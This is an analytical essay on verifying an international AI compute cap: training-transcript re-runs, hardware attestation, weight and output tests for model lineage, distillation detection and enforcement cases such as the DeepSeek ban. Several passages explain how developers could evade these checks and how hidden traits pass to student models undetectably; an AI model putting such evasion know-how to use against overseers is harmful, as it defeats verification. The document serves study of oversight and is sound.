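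Inspectors can check the answers on a form against each other. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 270,000 chip-days, so a form that listed that total and only 50,000 chip-days would be inconsistent. This check catches careless mistakes but not a false account whose figures are consistent.

The EU also makes developers publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they must publish it by the time the model goes on the EU market. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, and none for another 46 models that AIAL thinks need one. AIAL has graded 64 summaries so far. The French company Pleias got the top grade for both transparency and usefulness, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both. The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

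Even a perfect summary of training data would provide little evidence that a model complied with a compute cap, because it doesn't cover computation. Still, companies with a lot of European business are already leaving gaps in this fairly simple public document, and a full training record is a much bigger request.

### What a signature proves

A developer can tie its declaration about a model's training to a particular file of weights. It computes a hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even one weight. It then signs the hash and the declaration with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this declaration for this file, and that nobody has changed either since.

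*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that creates such a record during training. An engineer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, which runs the job and issues a signed list of its inputs and outputs. This is better than a signature the developer adds afterwards, because the platform records what it ran. The buyer still has to trust whoever operates the platform, and in a haven that might be the developer.

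Suppose the haven's developer signs a statement that its model took 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, just under the draft treaty's cap. The signature stops a reseller from changing the number and gives prosecutors someone to charge if the number is false, but it doesn't show that the number is true. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the EU form accepts the service's web address as evidence of authenticity, but the address identifies only the service, not the weights behind it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that people can strip or forge the provenance data that accompanies open weights.

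### Repeating parts of the training

Inspectors can check a developer's account of how a model was trained by repeating part of the training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that developers keep a transcript of each large run, detailed enough for someone else to retrace it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a procedure for checking such transcripts and tried it on small language models.

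Choi and colleagues started from a 2021 method for settling who owns a model. That method only had to catch cheats who used less computation than honest training would require, but they wanted to catch people willing to use more. A compute agreement needs that higher standard because a developer in a haven would be lying to hide extra computation, not to save money.

Before training, the developer computes a hash of its whole dataset, which determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model will see the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would change both, so it is very hard to find a second dataset afterwards that would produce the same model if actually trained on. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, as most large developers do anyway. After training, it gives the inspector the data,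 code, settings and checkpoints.

The inspector first measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for odd jumps. The inspector then tests for memorisation. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. If the developer claims to have used certain articles between the tenth and eleventh checkpoints, the model's improvement on those articles should be greatest at the eleventh. Finally, the inspector loads the tenth checkpoint, trains it on the listed data, and checks whether the result is close enough to the eleventh.

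With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Re-running segments adds computation in proportion to how much the inspector repeats. Choi and colleagues' main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less than the draft treaty's cap. They also tested the memorisation effect on published models with up to a billion weights and, encouragingly, found that it grew stronger with size.

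The procedure can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. This is a serious weakness when checking for a hidden backdoor or a copyright violation, but less serious when enforcing a compute cap, because a developer would have to misdescribe most of the run to report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP as a tenth of that.

Two other gaps matter more. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because nobody can fix the data in advance. DeepSeek trained R1 partly this way. Distillation is also a problem. If a much larger model had generated the training text, the re-run would still match perfectly, because the transcript includes the text but not the computation used to train that model.

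### How many segments to check

An inspector who checks randomly chosen segments of a training record can calculate the chance of catching a false record. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share *s* of the segments is invented and the inspector checks *k* segments, the chance of finding at least one invented segment is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If half the segments are invented, ten checks will almost certainly find one (99.9%). If only 1% are invented, ten checks will find one less than 10% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. These figures assume that the developer submits a fixed record before learning which segments the inspector will choose.

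Nguyen and colleagues also tried to avoid re-running altogether by looking for suspicious patterns in training statistics. These patterns did not distinguish invented runs from honest ones, so detection depended mostly on re-running. In tests on networks with at most 500,000 weights, their system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs. It took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the inspector trains a reference model for comparison. Inspectors checking a model near the cap this way would have to train another model near the cap.

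### Why honest re-runs do not match exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a long sum, and different chips add in different orders. As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, even a correct re-run may therefore not match the original bit for bit, and small differences can build up over a long run. Inspectors can tolerate some difference or require developers to train in a way that avoids it.

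Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) take the tolerant approach in *OVIG*. They measure how much honest re-runs differ across ten GPUs, then reject any sampled interval that differs by more. They compare gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights at each step, because a deviation can be harder to see once it has passed into the weights. The system accepted none of the deviations they tested. It rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1% when they reused the same tolerance under other settings. Checking increased computation by 14.3%, not counting the initial measurements.

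Even if each check wrongly failed honest developers only 0.5% of the time, an audit of 20 intervals would fail about one in ten of them, so inspectors should repeat a failed check before refusing a model.

Su and colleagues consider a company that pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The customer chooses the data and settings, so the auditors know in advance what should happen. Su and colleagues also assume that most of the auditors are honest, that somebody has measured the tolerance honestly, and that the provider cares about losing its deposit if it cheats. A haven's developer would write its own training plan, and one backed by a government might not mind losing a deposit.

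The stricter approach now works for a whole language model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step of the main training run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Their software forces every chip to add numbers in the same order and keeps the training data in a fixed order, regardless of how many machines take part. They published the full dataset and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so many people would each check a few steps.

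Training this way took about five times as long as ordinary training on the same six machines, which had 48 H100s in total. The slowdown might matter less to a developer working under a compute cap, because the cap limits operations and the slower method uses roughly the same number of them. The developer would mostly need more chip time. But inspectors who estimated the computation from chip-days alone would overstate it about fivefold. OPEN-1B is also still a small model, trained with around 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/250 of the draft treaty's cap.

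### Keeping trade secrets

Donaghy and colleagues had no secrets to protect, but most leading developers would be very reluctant to give a foreign inspector their data, code and weights. Shavit suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar proposal and notes that re-running parts of a training run can verify practically every property of it. The developer would still hand over its most valuable secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on who built the cluster, who guards it, and what may leave the building.

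Cryptography might one day remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. In principle, a developer could prove every step of its training this way. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

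Liang and colleagues' own method is much faster because it proves how well a finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then picks some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between proving each update and proving a property of the result. A buyer might well want the second kind of proof, but it would not help enforce a cap, since the score does not show how many operations were used in training.

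### Evidence from the data centre

An accurate training transcript may not show where the developer trained the model. The same data, settings and starting weights produce nearly the same model anywhere, and exactly the same model with OPEN-1B's software. The more exactly a training run can be reproduced, the less the weights can reveal about where it took place, so evidence of location has to come from the chips and the building.

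Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated how close each is to practical use. These are the ones most directly relevant to a model's history.

| Evidence | What it can show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
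| Power readings | That a large cluster is busy | Usable now, but only roughly |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in the building and what records the operator keeps | Usable now |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Operation counters on chips | How much computation each chip has done | Needs research |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip is running | Needs research for large training runs |
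| Re-running from a transcript | How the developer produced the weights | Needs research |

The methods that work now have limits. Billing records cover one provider at a time and miss companies that own their chips. Software can recognise AI training from power and network readings with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers trying to disguise their work. Power readings cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm. Inspections have the strongest record in other treaties, but inspectors can't watch every site at once.

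Timed replies from chips could help most in proving where a model was trained. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. This would locate the chip but wouldn't show which model it trained. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

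Shavit's proposal would supply that link by having the chip's built-in software occasionally save a copy, or a hash, of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every saved copy to one of its transcripts. An unmatched copy would point to an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2025 that such logging was one to five years away.

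Attestation would make these logs harder to fake. The chip signs a report with a key that nobody can extract from the chip. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the report shows what software is running and on which device. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but according to Ansari it does not yet work for jobs that use several chips together, and a large training run uses thousands. The H100 also counts its own operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

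Another idea is to record the data passing between chips without altering the chips themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for inspectors to check later. The device is still a design, and someone would have to compare its recordings with a transcript.

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are the least ready. Counters and similar features could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread through the world's data centres. Parties could start sooner with human inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors continuously verify chip use at every declared cluster and switch off any chips whose use they could not check well enough. This would be expensive and intrusive, but it would not require new chips.

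### When the haven and the developer refuse

If the haven keeps inspectors out and the developer keeps its records closed, very little of this evidence is available. Outsiders can still look for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find those above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A cluster of about 1,000 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's cap in under two weeks. BLOOM, an open model whose training used a little over half the compute the cap allows, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts.

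More AI chips have been traced to their owners than to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only the facilities that house 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with spies, customs data and informants could do better. It might learn that a company had enough chips in the haven to break the cap, but it would have much more trouble showing that those chips had trained the model now on sale, unless someone inside the company talked.

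### Why the seller should have to prove origin

A developer that trained its model in a party state wants to show that it did so, and can arrange the proof in advance. The local regulator has monitored the data centre, billing records show which chips the developer used, and inspectors can re-run parts of the training transcript and compare the results with the weights the chips saved at the time. If all of this evidence agrees, the developer has shown where it trained the model, and nobody needs to investigate any other country.

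A government that wants to prove a model was trained in a haven outside the agreement must get its evidence from people who lose money if it succeeds. It can usually only argue by elimination. Shavit points out that inspectors can show that a forbidden training run did not happen partly by establishing which runs did. Similarly, if the parties to the agreement had accounted for every large cluster on their own territory, and a model too big to train on a small cluster matched none of the runs there, its developer had probably trained it elsewhere.

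That inference could be wrong, because somebody might have hidden a cluster inside a party state, and it would not identify the country responsible. A court would probably want more evidence before convicting anyone. But a legal presumption against undocumented models could make the inference enough to keep a model off the market until the seller produced its records. Refusing to cooperate would then block the developer's sales instead of protecting it.

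This would also be fairer to honest developers in a haven than it first appears, because a company that had stayed under the cap could offer its transcript for re-running without its government's permission, unless local law forbade it. The company might never prove exactly where its chips were, but the parties mainly need to know how much computation it used. It could not yet be sure of succeeding, because nobody has shown that the method works on runs near the cap, and reinforcement learning and distillation would remain open to dispute. Parties that had chosen a ban by country because of that uncertainty should reconsider the ban as the tests improve.

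Once training is over, developers cannot create most of the records needed to prove how a model was trained. They have to fix the starting weights and the order of the data before training, and save checkpoints during it. The parties should therefore publish their requirements well before the agreement takes effect.

A dishonest seller could still submit a genuine transcript from a different model's training run. For example, a company that built its product on a haven's open weights could claim the product was a small model it had trained itself, and submit that model's transcript. Officials could check whether the training recorded in the transcript produces the product's weights, but only if they could get a copy of those weights. If the company offered only remote access, they would have to judge from the product's answers which model it was built on.

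## Whether a model's descendants can be recognised after fine-tuning and distillation

A company that conceals its use of the haven's model may still leave evidence in its product. A fine-tuned product keeps the haven's weights, usually with only slight changes, while a distilled one resembles the haven's model only in its behaviour. Inspectors can often recognise a fine-tuned product, especially if they can examine its weights, but they are much less likely to recognise a distilled one.

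### Comparing weights

A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains thousands of units with their own weights. Developers set these weights at random before training, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have similar units in the same positions. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model inherits its units in their existing order.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. They take the same layer from two models and compare every unit in one with every unit in the other, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. They then pair off the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and check whether the partners sit in the same positions. The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

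ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If every unit pairs with the unit of the same number, every d is zero and ρ is 1. If five units pair, in order, with units 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, then Σd² is 14 and ρ is 0.3. A ρ of 0.3 could easily be a coincidence with five units, but practically never with thousands. Zhu and colleagues convert ρ into a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong from unrelated models, and combine the p-values from all layers.

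Among 21 public models with the same design as Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama, 69 of the 210 possible pairs were related, and the test identified all 69 with negligible p-values. For unrelated models, the p-values are exact if at least one of the two developers trained in the usual way. A regulator that acted only on p-values below one in a million would then wrongly link about one unrelated pair in a million.

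Heavy fine-tuning did not hide the relationship. One of the 21 models, Llemma, is Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number Meta used for the original. The European guidelines treat a modifier as a provider above one-third, so a company could count as the provider of a new model even though the model's weights still plainly showed its origin.

The test is also unaffected by similarities that come only from similar training. Zhu and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the test never falsely linked them.

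A second version of the test works on models of different designs. It gives no exact guarantee, but its results were spread much as chance would predict on the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero on every related pair. Zhu and colleagues could also tell which layers of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first. If a company in a party state and a developer in a haven both fine-tune the original Llama, the test will link their products even though neither used the other's work. Inspectors would have to compare both products with Llama before accusing anyone.

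Many other methods reduce each model to a fingerprint, a pattern meant to identify it and its descendants, and score how similar two fingerprints are. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive fine-tuning noticeably lowered the scores of two older weight-based fingerprints, while a newer method's scores stayed close to 1 on every fine-tuned model. Pruning, which removes weights to reduce the computation a model needs, can lower scores further. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that the scores of the same two older methods collapsed under aggressive pruning. Scores for a fingerprint based on attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another, never fell below 0.98.

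An inspector needs a test that gives high scores to a model's real descendants and low scores to unrelated models. According to *Who Built This Model?* (2026), existing methods can fail to tell models apart in many lineage cases.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A dispute over two Chinese models shows the problem with having no agreed standard for how low those other scores should be. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group measured how widely the attention weights varied within each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' layer-by-layer profiles.

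Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied developing Pangu by further training another company's model. It said its engineers had used some open-source code and followed the licences. Critics of the method objected that models nobody suspected of being related could also score high on it. Another anonymous author, who claimed to work on Pangu, then accused colleagues of reusing Qwen, an accusation outsiders could not check.

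A correlation of 0.927 means little until someone has calculated the same figure for many unrelated pairs of models. It would be strong evidence of descent if separately trained models of similar size usually scored 0.5, but weak evidence if they often scored 0.85. The strict version of Zhu and colleagues' test doesn't need this comparison, because they know how the statistic is distributed for unrelated models. But that version requires two models of the same design, and Pangu Pro MoE splits its layers into many specialised parts while Qwen2.5-14B does not. An examiner would have had to use the second version, which lacks the exact guarantee.

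Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so both sides could at least examine the same evidence. Its best defence would have been complete records of the original training run. Parties to a compute agreement would do well to choose their tests and publish the error rates before a case arises, since a company facing exclusion from forty countries would contest the method at least as hard as Huawei did. Researchers are still pursuing the approach, and *modelDNA* (2026), a newer tool for verifying lineage, lists HonestAGI's paper first among its references.

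### Comparing answers

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for products available only through remote access. It uses only the outputs of the product and the suspected parent model. They send both the same short, random prompts, avoiding any whose next word is obvious, such as "To be or not to", and record only the next token. The statistic, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two models choose the same token.

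No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree quite often. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also measure the product's agreement with a set of control models. They conclude that the product descends from the suspected parent only if μ is significantly higher for that parent than for every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose a product agrees with the haven's model on 55% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The gap is nearly eight times the typical chance variation, so the product is clearly more like the haven's model than the control. Whether the gap exists because the product descends from the haven's model or because the controls were badly chosen cannot be determined from these statistics.

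Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two benchmarks, one of models with 1 to 4 billion weights and one of smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, they found 80% to 90% of the descendants (the recall), and 90% to 95% of their positive findings were correct (the precision). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities unrelated to descent. They got similar accuracy with about 500 better-chosen prompts.

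In the benchmark of smaller models, 383 of 531 were descendants, and with 2,000 prompts recall was 77% and precision 92%. In a market of 1,000 models with the same mix, 721 would be descendants. At those rates, inspectors would find 555 of them, miss 166, and wrongly flag 48 other models.

A real market would probably contain far fewer descendants of barred models. Suppose there were 100 among 1,000 models. Inspectors would find 77 and miss 23, but the number of false accusations would depend on what kind of mistake caused those 48. If they all came from matching a real descendant to the wrong parent, there would be about 7 false accusations in this market. If they all came from the 279 unrelated models, the error rate would be 17%, and the market's 900 unrelated models would produce about 155 false accusations, twice the number of correct ones.

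Inspectors do better if they already suspect a particular parent. Precision was then very close to 100%, with similar recall. Officials enforcing a ban on a few known haven models would often have a specific parent in mind, but they would still need good controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in one benchmark and below 10% in the other, which included specialised models for medicine and programming.

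Shared training data can also cause false matches. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pythia, a family of research models. Two Pythia models were trained separately on nearly the same text, with duplicates removed for one of them. They agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one fine-tuned copy agreed with its parent on only 77.1%. The method of Nikolić and colleagues would have classed the two separately trained models as parent and child. Large developers all train on much of the same public web, so an honest company's model could easily be mistaken for a descendant of another company's.

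If the haven has published its model's weights, inspectors can also calculate the probability the model gives to every possible next word. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for inspectors who can do this for the parent model but can only exchange text with the suspected descendant. The test would suit a product that a company built on a haven's open weights and offers only through an API.

For now, a match between two models' answers is a good reason to demand the weights, but not to refuse the product. The largest models in Nikolić and colleagues' benchmarks had 4 billion parameters, and the models that a compute cap is meant to prevent would be far larger.

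### Traces of the order of training

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test is much less likely to confuse shared data with shared ancestry. Like Choi and colleagues' check of training transcripts, it relies on the fact that a model's memory of its training text fades as training continues. Developers normally shuffle their data, so another developer training on the same text would almost certainly use it in a different order. A fine-tuned copy, however, keeps faint traces of the order used to train its parent.

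To run the test, an examiner needs the parent's training data in order. The examiner samples passages from it and asks how probable the suspected descendant finds each one. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the examiner subtracts the result for an unrelated reference model:

score = log(probability under the suspected descendant) − log(probability under the reference model)

The statistic is again Spearman's correlation, this time between a passage's score and its position in the parent's training. In a descendant, later passages tend to score higher. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the examiner can compensate by testing many passages. With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is ten times the typical chance variation.

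Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open research family, with 1 to 12 billion weights. All but six gave p-values of about one in a hundred million or less. In three of those six, the fine-tuning that weakened the traces also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. If the developer shuffled the training data, examiners can set the false-alarm rate exactly, however similar the two models' training texts are.

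The documentation for one widely used Pythia model wrongly lists the deduplicated version of the data as its training set. The test revealed the error because the traces matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Questioning a commercial service this way would have cost only about $180 at the prices OpenAI charged for a small model in May 2025. Many services return text without probabilities, but Kuditipudi and colleagues could estimate the probabilities by sampling answers. With one answer to each of three million prompts, they obtained a p-value of 0.00016 for a model with 7 billion weights.

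The main obstacle is getting the training order. A haven's developer could refuse to provide it, although Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could protect its secrets by disclosing the order of only some of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. Regulators in party states would have better access to their own developers' records. The test may therefore be most useful to honest sellers. A company accused of using a haven's model could show that its product descends from a permitted one, though it would also have to show that it hadn't mixed in weights from the haven.

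Most of these experiments used models from developers who had no reason to hide the models' ancestry, and a company that tried to remove the traces would be harder to catch.

### Detecting distillation

Weight comparisons do not reveal distillation, so any evidence of it has to come from how the student behaves. If the student started from its own random weights, Zhu and colleagues' test classifies it as independent of the teacher, which is correct under their definition.

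Similar behaviour has innocent explanations, though. Two models may explain photosynthesis in nearly the same words because both learned from the same textbooks. The web also contains a lot of text generated by popular chatbots, so a model can pick up a chatbot's phrases, or even its name, even if nobody queried that chatbot for training data.

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that examining a student model alone was an unreliable way to identify its teacher, and that comparing the student with an earlier version of itself worked much better. They collect several possible teachers' answers to public questions and measure how much better the later version predicts each teacher's answers than the earlier version did. The most likely teacher is the one whose answers show the largest average improvement per token. The comparison removes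 most of the effect of what both versions had already learned from the web.

They trained 24 student models, with roughly 1.5 to 4 billion weights, on about a thousand answers each, and kept the 19 that distillation had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. It also succeeded with ten candidates on seven public models whose exact training prompts the examiners did not know, including the six that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. In a separate experiment, the signal appeared after a student had trained on only 32 answers.

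Identifying a student's teacher is easier than establishing that the student was distilled from another model at all. To establish distillation, the best candidate teacher has to beat the runner-up by a clear margin on two sets of questions. By this stricter standard, Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students. These were all 12 students whose teachers wrote out their reasoning and one of the seven taught by a Llama model that did not.

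They then removed the true teacher from the list to see whether the method would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they had set the margin without any students of that teacher, it did so in 5 of 19 cases. A regulator investigating the first students of a new haven model would face that higher error rate.

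The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. A haven that published a model's weights would normally expose the reasoning too, but one that sold access through an API could hide it.

The method also needs an earlier version of the student, and regulators could require companies in party states to keep one. Without a suitable version, the results are hard to interpret. Rawat and colleagues had none for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a far older model, and they treat their findings about GPT-OSS as highly uncertain. They had a better comparison for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, because Alibaba had released a preview of it before R1 came out. The final version's answers were clearly closer to R1's than the preview's were, which suggests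 that Alibaba may have trained it on R1's answers.

All this assumes that the model learned from one teacher, in the last stage of training. If a company had a second model rewrite the haven model's answers before training on them, Rawat and colleagues do not know whether the method would identify the haven model or the second model as the teacher.

Other researchers examine the student's internal workings. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which could help if the haven kept its model private. Its tests include image generators, and it is unclear how well the method would work on large language models. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) covers models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, that use only a few of them to process each word. It argues that a student inherits its teacher's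 pattern of choosing experts, and that this pattern is harder to disguise than the wording of answers.

### Hidden traits

A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to adopt a preference, such as a love of owls, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a student on the rest. The student often came to share the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a cat-loving teacher's student answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

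When a teacher model was instructed to love owls, a student model trained on numbers the teacher wrote came to love owls too, mainly when both started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it picks up the preference. That direction means something else in a different model, so the preference usually doesn't transfer.

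Subliminal learning can sometimes occur between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment on small models, including Pythia models that mostly had 160 million weights. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison student did. The comparison students were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

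| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The student becomes more likely to name the animal. Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the model, while Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights.

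Hidden traits can at most suggest lineage. If a product shared an odd and otherwise unexplained preference with a haven's model, inspectors would have reason to compare the weights, but they would learn very little from the absence of one. The finding matters more for safety, because a company that fine-tuned a haven's open-weight model on text from a version of the same model could pass on a fault that nobody could detect by reading the text. Parties might reasonably treat the resulting product more strictly than a student model with a different base.

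### Who can see the queries

The owner of a teacher model can look for distillation without examining any student model, because a student's developer has to collect a great many of the teacher's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

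By September, Anthropic had identified five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of those exchanges to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The Alibaba campaign ran from May to July, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Some campaigns also got Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic normally hides from users, which Rawat and colleagues found very important for identifying a teacher model.

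Such logs are good evidence that someone collected the answers, but they do not show what the collector did with them or how much a later model gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the American disclosures, including Anthropic's, do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. A regulator would have a stronger case if the logs and a test of the student pointed to the same teacher.

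Anthropic looks for distillation because it loses business to rivals that copy Claude. Under a compute agreement, the teacher model's owner would usually have the opposite incentive. A developer in a haven might be glad to sell millions of answers to companies in party states, and would have no reason to report those customers to governments that had banned its model.

If the teacher is an open-weight model, there may be no log at all, because a company can download the model and generate the text on its own machines. Matching the biggest campaign Anthropic has reported would take 151 million answers, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP if the model had a hundred billion weights and each answer ran to a thousand tokens. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaties would leave undeclared, could do that in three weeks.

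The student's training would be easier to find, because it would take place in a party state and, for a large model, in a data centre that inspectors monitor. Inspectors could ask the company for its training text and the source of each part. If the company said that its own permitted model had generated a few hundred billion words of worked solutions, inspectors could ask for the records of the machines the model ran on.

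## Whether bans on models can be enforced

Recognising a banned model achieves little unless somebody removes it. No government has yet tried to remove a model because of where its developer trained it, but several have tried to keep out DeepSeek, either because the company is Chinese or because of how it handles personal data. They have had to work through the same public buyers, cloud companies and app stores that a compute agreement would depend on.

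### The American order to remove DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. DHS did not publish the order until 20 October, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the Homeland Security Secretary's letter to 26 June, so some agencies may have known about the ban for almost four months before the public did.

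The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a council of federal agencies recommend excluding a supplier. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the council must first assess the risk, consider less intrusive measures and notify the supplier. DHS argued that DeepSeek keeps data in China, where the government can demand access to it, and that the company's own service collects personal details and may track users. It added that the models themselves might contain malware or other security flaws. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns would apply equally to American models.

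The US order to remove DeepSeek products applies to federal civilian agencies. They must take DeepSeek off their approved product lists and the online markets they buy from. They must also remove existing products immediately or ask the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, for an exception. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order also exempts the agencies' national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use in such systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

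Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. A supplier whose software relied on DeepSeek could therefore have helped an agency argue for an exception only if the agency had told it about the order.

The order's effect so far is hard to judge. Some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek on their own initiative, so they may have had little to remove. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the published documents do not estimate the cost to agencies or suppliers, and that DHS does not allege any leak of federal data.

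### Which products the order covers

The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's own products and any third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not define that phrase, so it is unclear which third-party products it covers. A compute agreement that barred products "based on" a model trained outside it would have the same problem.

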